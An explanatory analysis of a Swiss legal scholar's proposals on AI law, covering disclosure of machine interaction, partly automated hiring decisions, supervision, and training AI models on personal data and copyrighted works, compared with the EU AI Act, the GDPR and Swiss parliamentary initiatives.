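The duty is also harder to apply to text. A platform can try to establish whether a recording is real, but with the automatically generated fake news about electoral fraud that Thouvenin also mentions, it would have to judge whether the claim is true. The 2021 position paper opposed using the law to judge political statements themselves.

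### Recognising a machine

Article 15 of the treaty requires states to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people who interact with an AI system learn that they are not dealing with a human. Thouvenin reads this as rarely applying to private actors, since talking to a shop's chatbot hardly affects democracy. He still wants a general rule, because most people seem to want to know and the burden is modest.

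Often no notice is needed because people can easily tell that they are dealing with a machine, such as a robot that carries plates through a restaurant. This is less clear with a chatbot that has a human name and a generated portrait, so its operator should design the conversation so that users can tell. Thouvenin would require an explicit notice only if that is impossible or makes little sense, because he wants to avoid another version of the cookie banner.

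Article 50 of the AI Act contains a similar rule, also with an exception for obvious cases, but it applies to the providers who develop the systems, while Thouvenin would place the duty on the operator. Unlike the duty he and Volz proposed in 2024, his 2026 version covers any interaction with a machine, which makes it technology-neutral.

The 2021 position paper already proposed putting this rule in the Data Protection Act, and Thouvenin would place it next to the existing duty on automated decisions. The Act is an imperfect fit, because a serving robot may process no personal data, but he sees no better statute. The federal data protection commissioner believes the Act already implies such a duty where personal data is involved. Thouvenin thinks this reading takes some "legal imagination" and prefers an explicit rule.

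### Who decides on a job application

Since September 2023, the Data Protection Act has required companies to tell people about a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal effects for them or significantly affects them. The person can then state her view and ask for a human to review the decision. She can also ask for the logic behind it. The duty does not apply if she has expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and grants what she asked for.

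The rule has had little practical effect so far because few companies leave important decisions entirely to software. More often, the software makes a recommendation and an employee confirms it. Suppose a program rejects a job application and a recruiter signs off without examining the file. The result for the applicant is the same as if no recruiter had been involved, but as Thouvenin reads the current law, the company does not have to inform her because a recruiter signed off.

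Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when their own judgement would reveal a mistake. Thouvenin cites a review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, who explain that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort, especially under stress or time pressure. A recruiter with 200 applications to process by the evening, for example, has good reason to keep accepting the machine's recommendations. The bias is stronger if people must justify departing from a recommendation.

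Many lawyers and some politicians have therefore called for extending the duty to partly automated decisions, and the Bundesamt für Justiz thought this could be beneficial. Thouvenin would instead replace "solely" with "essentially". The table compares the three wordings, assuming that the rejection significantly affects the applicant.

| How the company rejects the application | "Solely" (current law) | "Essentially" (Thouvenin) | "Partly" (others) |
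|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects it and nobody looks at it | Duty to inform | Duty to inform | Duty to inform |
| The software rejects it and a recruiter merely signs off | No duty | Duty to inform | Duty to inform |
| A recruiter studies the file and also considers the software's score | No duty | Probably no duty | Duty to inform |

Thouvenin objects to the word "partly" because it would cover any decision in which a machine contributed to the assessment, even if a person essentially made the decision. As automation spreads, companies would soon have to give notice of a great many unproblematic decisions. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the duty would still apply only to decisions with legal or significant effects and would not cover, for example, a company's use of software to sort its invoices.

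His wording leaves out some decisions affected by the automation bias he cites. A recruiter who reads a file carefully can still be influenced by having already seen a score of 31 out of 100, but because she contributed to the decision, it would probably not be "essentially" automated. The wording would also be difficult to enforce, since only the company knows whether she spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the application.

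EU law offers two other solutions. The Bundesamt für Justiz points to a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. The court extended the rule to cases where a human makes the final decision, without any change to the statute. The AI Act limits the duty to listed high-risk areas such as recruitment, where companies will have to inform people even if the system only assists with the decision.

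Thouvenin's preferred wording has changed little since 2024, when he and Volz proposed covering "largely" automated decisions. His 2026 article even lists a 2020 essay he wrote with Alfred Früh among the calls to include partly automated decisions. But he has become more doubtful about the duty itself. In 2024, he and Volz considered its content appropriate and only its scope too narrow, whereas in 2026 he asks why it exists at all. Companies generally do not have to give reasons for their decisions, and he found no substantive justification for the duty in the government's explanation of the bill or in the parliamentary debates.

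He also doubts that people notice the information. Companies usually put it in their general privacy policies, as the insurer Swiss Life and the telecoms company Swisscom do, and studies show that most people do not read them. He would want empirical research on whether people find the notices useful before anyone extends the duty to all partly automated decisions.

For his moderate extension, Thouvenin considers a general notice enough. Anyone interested could then ask, free of charge and without giving reasons, whether the company automated a particular decision and how. Only after that would they have the right to state their view and demand a human review. This spares companies many individual notices, but it makes things harder for a rejected job applicant, who must first suspect that software made the decision. The company then normally has 30 days to answer, and someone else may have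 the job by the time a human looks at her file.

### Evidence and supervision

If the applicant wants to sue, she has to prove her claim without knowing how the software works. Thouvenin and Volz think existing procedural law can solve much of this problem. Judges weigh evidence freely and, where strict proof is impossible, may find it enough that something is very probably true. They can also order a company to produce its documentation. The applicant might even use her right of access to her data to prepare a discrimination claim, if the discrimination also violates her personality rights.

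A court can order a company to hand over only documents that exist. The AI Act therefore requires extensive documentation for high-risk systems. Thouvenin and Volz consider this requirement unnecessary in many cases and insufficient in others. They would rather shift the burden of proof in certain cases, such as discrimination. A rejected applicant would only have to show that the decision was plausibly linked to a protected characteristic, and the company would have to prove that the decision was justified. A company that expects to carry this burden has a strong reason to keep records, but only if it believes that rejected applicants will sue.

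Public supervision would matter most to people who never sue. Article 26 of the treaty requires effective oversight by bodies that are functionally independent of government and parliament and have sufficient powers and expertise. The Bundesamt für Justiz found that no Swiss authority covers the treaty's whole scope, so parliament must extend the powers of existing bodies or create a new one. The data protection commissioner could supervise the rules on machines and automated decisions, because Thouvenin would put both in the Data Protection Act. The duties he proposes for platforms would come under a different statute. He has announced a separate article on supervision.

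## Training AI models on personal data and copyrighted works

The AI Convention has no rules on training data, but Thouvenin wants Swiss law to address it explicitly. Developers train models on huge collections of text, images and recordings. Much of this material contains personal data, and copyright protects much of it. A portrait photo on a website can raise both issues, because it contains personal data about the person shown and the photographer may hold the copyright.

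Thouvenin makes a similar argument about personal data and copyrighted works. He says that training normally conflicts with the existing rules, that developers cannot ask everyone for consent, and that parliament did not have AI training in mind when it wrote the exceptions that might allow it. He therefore wants parliament to add a specific permission for training to each statute. Under his proposals, the photographer who took a portrait could either take a payment or forbid its use, while the person in it would get no payment and could object but might not succeed.

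### Why training breaches data protection principles

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. Swiss law lets private companies process personal data as long as they respect certain principles. A company that breaches one of these principles violates the personality rights of the person concerned, unless it can rely on consent, a statute or an overriding interest.

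Thouvenin (2025), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen*, finds that training regularly breaches two of these principles, recognisability and purpose limitation. Recognisability requires that people can tell when someone collects and processes their data, but they rarely notice because developers usually buy datasets or copy websites automatically. Purpose limitation means that a company may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one.

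Thouvenin illustrates purpose limitation with two examples. Training a model to detect fractures on X-rays of broken bones is close enough to the original purpose of the X-rays. Training face recognition software on photos from social media serves a completely different purpose, so it breaches the principle. Training general-purpose models on personal data also breaches it, because people can use these models for anything.

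Thouvenin is more lenient about the amount of data. Under the principle of data minimisation, developers may use only the data their purpose requires, but he argues that training can require as much data as possible, since more data generally makes a model better. On this reading, the principle hardly limits developers. He also thinks they may usually keep the data after training, for instance to retrain the model or to use as evidence in a lawsuit.

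### The overriding interest

Consent is impractical because large datasets cover too many people, and hardly any statute requires or permits training, so the remaining justification is an overriding interest. The Data Protection Act lists typical cases, including processing for purposes "not related to specific persons", such as research, planning and statistics. A statistician who calculates average incomes from tax records does not want to learn anything about a particular taxpayer. Thouvenin applies the same idea to developers, who want a model that performs a task well and do not draw conclusions about the people in the data.

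This justification could also cover the photos used for face recognition, so the developer may be allowed to train the system in both examples, even though only one involves a breach of purpose limitation. Thouvenin assesses the later use of a system separately from its training. A person in the photos may find this separation artificial, because others could use the finished software to identify her in the street.

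The Act attaches three conditions to processing of this kind:

1. The company must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows. If that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, it must take other measures to prevent identification.
2. It may pass on sensitive data, such as health data, only in a form that does not identify anyone. If that is impossible, it must ensure that the recipient also uses the data only for purposes unrelated to specific persons.
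3. It may publish results only in a form that does not identify anyone.

Thouvenin expects developers to meet the first two conditions in most cases. For example, a hospital can remove patients' names from X-rays before giving them to a developer. The third condition is harder to meet because models memorise parts of their training data. He cites experiments in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted memorised data from language models. Two other Swiss lawyers, Rolf Weber and David Rosenthal, have said that using a model can amount to publishing the data it was trained on.

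Thouvenin disagrees, provided that the developer has made extraction so laborious that nobody is likely to try it. A model may meet this standard on release and fail it a year later because someone has found an easier method. The developer can't then fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Thouvenin thinks a developer who does not meet one of the conditions can still justify the training, because the Act's list contains only examples and a court can find an overriding interest in other cases. He expects the developer's interest to prevail, since training normally has no consequences for the people in the data. But if developers can rely on this general weighing of interests, the three conditions protect people less than they seem to.

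### The proposed clause and Article 88c GDPR

In 2025 Thouvenin suggested adding AI training to the statutory list of typical overriding interests, but thought guidance from the data protection commissioner might also be enough. In his March 2026 article, he recommends the addition, but would let developers rely on it only if they had taken sufficient measures to prevent anyone from extracting personal data from the trained model. He considers the law fairly clear already, but thinks the issue is important enough for an explicit rule.

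The condition fits AI training better than the existing three because it addresses how a model could expose someone. But the clause would apply only to AI models, so it would not be technology-neutral.

Thouvenin compares his clause with Article 88c, which the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR in November 2025. Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI systems, whereas Thouvenin's clause covers only training, validation and testing. A further exception would allow the use of specially protected data, such as health data, under certain conditions. The bill containing Article 88c was still a proposal when Thouvenin wrote in March 2026, and it is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that the EU adopted in July 2026.

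The Commission's text is stricter than Thouvenin's in one respect, because it gives people an unconditional right to object. As he reads Swiss law, a developer can still claim an overriding interest after someone objects, but it is harder to do so.

Thouvenin had already called for broader permission in 2023. In *AI & IP*, he and Peter Georg Picht, who teaches competition and intellectual property law at Zurich, argued that European authorities should interpret the GDPR's research exceptions generously. They admitted that most authorities seemed to be moving the other way, and Italy's authority had ordered a stop to ChatGPT that March.

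### Losing control of one's data

The most serious objection to Thouvenin's position is that people lose control of their data without being asked. Suppose a woman posted holiday photos in 2014, and a company now trains a model on them. The company has to inform her, but if it cannot reach her with reasonable effort, Thouvenin thinks a general notice on its website is enough. She can ask the developer whether its dataset includes her data. She usually cannot ask a business that only uses the model, because he thinks the model contains no personal data from that business's perspective.

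A person's rights are strongest before the training, when she is least likely to know about it. If she objects afterwards, Thouvenin would generally let the developer's interest prevail, because removing one person's data from a model is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For the same reason, she cannot demand that the developer correct the model. She could have her data deleted only if the processing was unlawful, which he thinks is rarely the case.

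Thouvenin answers that she loses very little, because nobody uses the photos to find out about her or make decisions about her. That is a good answer to the claim that training harms her, at least if the developer prevents extraction. But she may object even if she suffers no harm, because she does not want a company to build a commercial product with her photos. Because Thouvenin starts from harms, his approach gives this wish little weight.

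### Which steps of training copy a work

Thouvenin has changed his mind about an important point on copyright. In March 2026 he published the article *Training von KI-Modellen und Urheberrecht* with the computational linguist Lena Jäger and six other researchers at the University of Zurich. The article examines three stages at which a developer might copy a work.

Before training, the developer collects the works and stores them in a database, often permanently. Nobody disputes that this is copying. During training, the computer makes further copies as it processes the data. Some lawyers consider these irrelevant, because copyright concerns people reading, hearing or seeing a work. The authors treat them as copies, but temporary ones, which the Copyright Act allows.

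The third stage is the trained model. In 2023, Thouvenin and Picht denied that it contains the works as such. In *Urheberrecht*, a white paper from June 2025, Thouvenin still maintained that training could hardly count as copying. He argued that when a model outputs an existing text, it generates the text anew rather than retrieving it from storage. By March 2026, he no longer thought this view was tenable. With suitable prompts, users can get a model to output works from its training data in identical or almost identical form. Thouvenin and his co-authors take this as proof that the model contains copies in the legal sense.

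Swiss scholars who had addressed whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them had all taken Thouvenin's earlier view, but foreign courts disagree with one another. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion contains no such copies, while a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's language models do.

Memorisation is good evidence for the works that users can extract, but weaker evidence for the rest, such as a blog post that the model processed once and that nobody can extract. The article does not explain why a court should treat both the same way.

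Under the new view, anyone who downloads an open model also copies the works inside it, so Thouvenin and his co-authors want a new exception to cover such downloads. Offering a model to the public could also count as making those works available, which requires permission too. They think it counts only if the provider has not taken suitable measures to keep the works out of the model's output.

This last point matches his position on personal data, where the same kind of measures determines whether a developer has published the data. He treats the model differently in the two fields. In copyright, the possibility of extraction shows that the model contains a copy, whoever holds the model. In data protection, whether the model contains personal data depends on whether the particular company has an interest in identifying people and could do so with reasonable effort. The difference is defensible,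 because a copy of a poem is still a copy if nobody looks at it, while information counts as personal data only if someone can link it to a person.

### Why the existing exceptions do not fit

Swiss copyright law has no exception for AI training. Companies may copy works for internal information, but they may not copy commercially available works in full, which developers usually do to train AI.

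The exception for scientific research is more promising. It covers commercial research and allows copies that a technical process requires, if the researcher has lawful access to the works. Some Swiss scholars apply it to AI training, but Thouvenin and his co-authors doubt that developing a commercial product counts as research. They also point out that rights holders would receive nothing, and that the exception does not apply to software. International copyright law does not allow exceptions that interfere with the normal exploitation of a work. Large rights holders have begun to sell licences for AI training, and free use could destroy this business.

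A collecting society, which manages rights for many authors, can also grant an extended collective licence that covers authors who are not its members. In his white paper, Thouvenin thought AI training would generally meet the requirements for such a licence. The 2026 article expresses more doubt, again because of the new licence market. The licence also benefits only the company that obtains it, and no Swiss collecting society manages rights in software.

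### Payment, opt-out or both

Thouvenin and his co-authors therefore propose a new exception for AI training and discuss three versions of it. The first would let developers train on works for free unless the rights holder opts out. The second is a statutory licence, under which developers may use any work but must pay a tariff to the collecting societies. The third is a statutory licence with an opt-out. The table shows what each would mean for a photographer with 300 pictures and an agency with 20 million, assuming both belong to a collecting society.

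| Version | Photographer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Free use with opt-out | Can allow the use for nothing or forbid it | Can opt out and sell a licence |
| Statutory licence | Receives a very small payment, cannot refuse | Receives the tariff, cannot refuse or negotiate |
| Statutory licence with opt-out | Receives a very small payment or forbids the use | Receives the tariff or opts out and sells a licence |

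The authors lean towards combining a statutory licence, under which rights holders are paid, with a right to opt out. If training were free, most rights holders would have little reason to allow it, and developers would lose many works. A statutory licence without an opt-out would prevent an agency from selling its collection on its own terms. Under the combination, the agency could opt out and continue its business, while a photographer would have a reason not to opt out because she would lose her payment.

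The weak point is the size of that payment, which Thouvenin and his co-authors expect to be negligible for most rights holders because large models use works by so many people. A photographer who dislikes AI companies would lose almost nothing by opting out. Many rights holders would probably stay in anyway, but because opting out takes effort. Thouvenin and his co-authors also suggest lower rates for small companies, and perhaps for systems that only classify things, since their output does not compete with the works.

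Copyright law is also territorial, and companies train most large models outside Switzerland. A Swiss tariff would mainly affect developers who train models there, unless parliament also applied it to the use of finished models.

### The EU's text and data mining exception

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of data to find patterns. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for this purpose, unless the rights holder has reserved the use. For works on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of. When Thouvenin and his co-authors wrote, the EU's Court of Justice still had to decide, among other questions, whether text and data mining includes training AI models.

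The EU's general exception corresponds to their version with free use and an opt-out. The AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such opt-outs. In June 2025, Thouvenin considered it important for Swiss law to match these rules. The 2026 article calls the match irrelevant because companies that sell in the EU must comply anyway, an argument he and Volz had already made about the AI Act.

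He has also become less confident about the opt-out. In 2025 he mentioned existing technical solutions and expected a standard to emerge. Nine months later no standard had emerged, although he and his co-authors thought one was technically feasible. If none does, they want Switzerland to do without an opt-out. Their preferred solution would then become a plain statutory licence, with the drawbacks they describe for the agency.

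### What models produce

The proposed exception would not cover a model's output. If a chatbot produces text too similar to an existing work, this infringes copyright unless another exception applies, such as the one for private use. The user is normally the main infringer, but the provider may also be liable. Thouvenin and his co-authors expect the risk of liability to encourage providers to prevent memorisation.

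Thouvenin has long opposed copyright protection for content that an AI system generates by itself. In 2023, he and Picht argued that only humans can be authors and that nobody needs an extra incentive to produce such content, because it costs almost nothing once the system exists. They also saw no need for a new kind of right, and judged that none of the new kinds introduced in the previous 50 years had been a success. The Unfair Competition Act already forbids companies from copying a competitor's finished product by technical means without reasonable effort of their own. They were more open to change on patents, and recommended letting applicants name an AI system as the inventor.

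A person who uses AI as a tool can still be an author. According to the 2025 white paper, a simple prompt is not enough, and the person must already have a sufficiently concrete design in mind and use the system to express it.

### The Gössi motion and the rights holders' case

Parliament has taken up the issue from the rights holders' side. On 20 December 2024, Petra Gössi, a Liberal member of the Council of States, the upper chamber, submitted motion 24.4596 to better protect intellectual property from misuse by AI. The original version would have required AI providers to obtain the rights holders' consent. The Council of States adopted the motion in March 2025, and the National Council later approved an amended version.

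Thouvenin's white paper rejects a general consent requirement. Developers would have to find and negotiate with countless rights holders, which could seriously hinder model development. Rights holders would gain less than they hope, because they can usually only suspect that a developer has used their works.

Rights holders also have good arguments. A model trained on an illustrator's work without her consent can imitate her style in thousands of new pictures, and customers may then stop commissioning her. If this happens often enough, fewer people will create new works, including those that future models would need. An American court accepted a similar point in 2025, when it ruled against a company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal database to develop a competing research tool. Thouvenin accepts much of this reasoning and therefore wants rights holders to be paid.

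News publishers have a further problem because chatbots can look up and summarise current articles. Thouvenin agrees that this can replace a visit to the newspaper's website, and his exception for training would not permit it. Parliament is dealing with the publishers' concerns in a separate bill on payment for journalistic content. In June 2026 it sent the bill back for review so that it would also address AI, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026). The Federal Council must now examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism, according to the updated version of Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025).

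The government is also working on general copyright rules for AI. Lena Leuenberger of the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property presented the project in Bern on 26 October 2026. Steiger (2026) sums up the plan in *KI und Urheberrecht* as payment, a licensing requirement and a reversed burden of proof. The payment matches Thouvenin's preferred solution. The licensing requirement would go further than he does if developers had to negotiate with each rights holder. Reversing the burden of proof would help rights holders who suspect that a developer has used their works but cannot show it. Thouvenin and his co-authors would address that problem by making developers disclose what they trained on, and possibly by letting rights holders ask about their own works.
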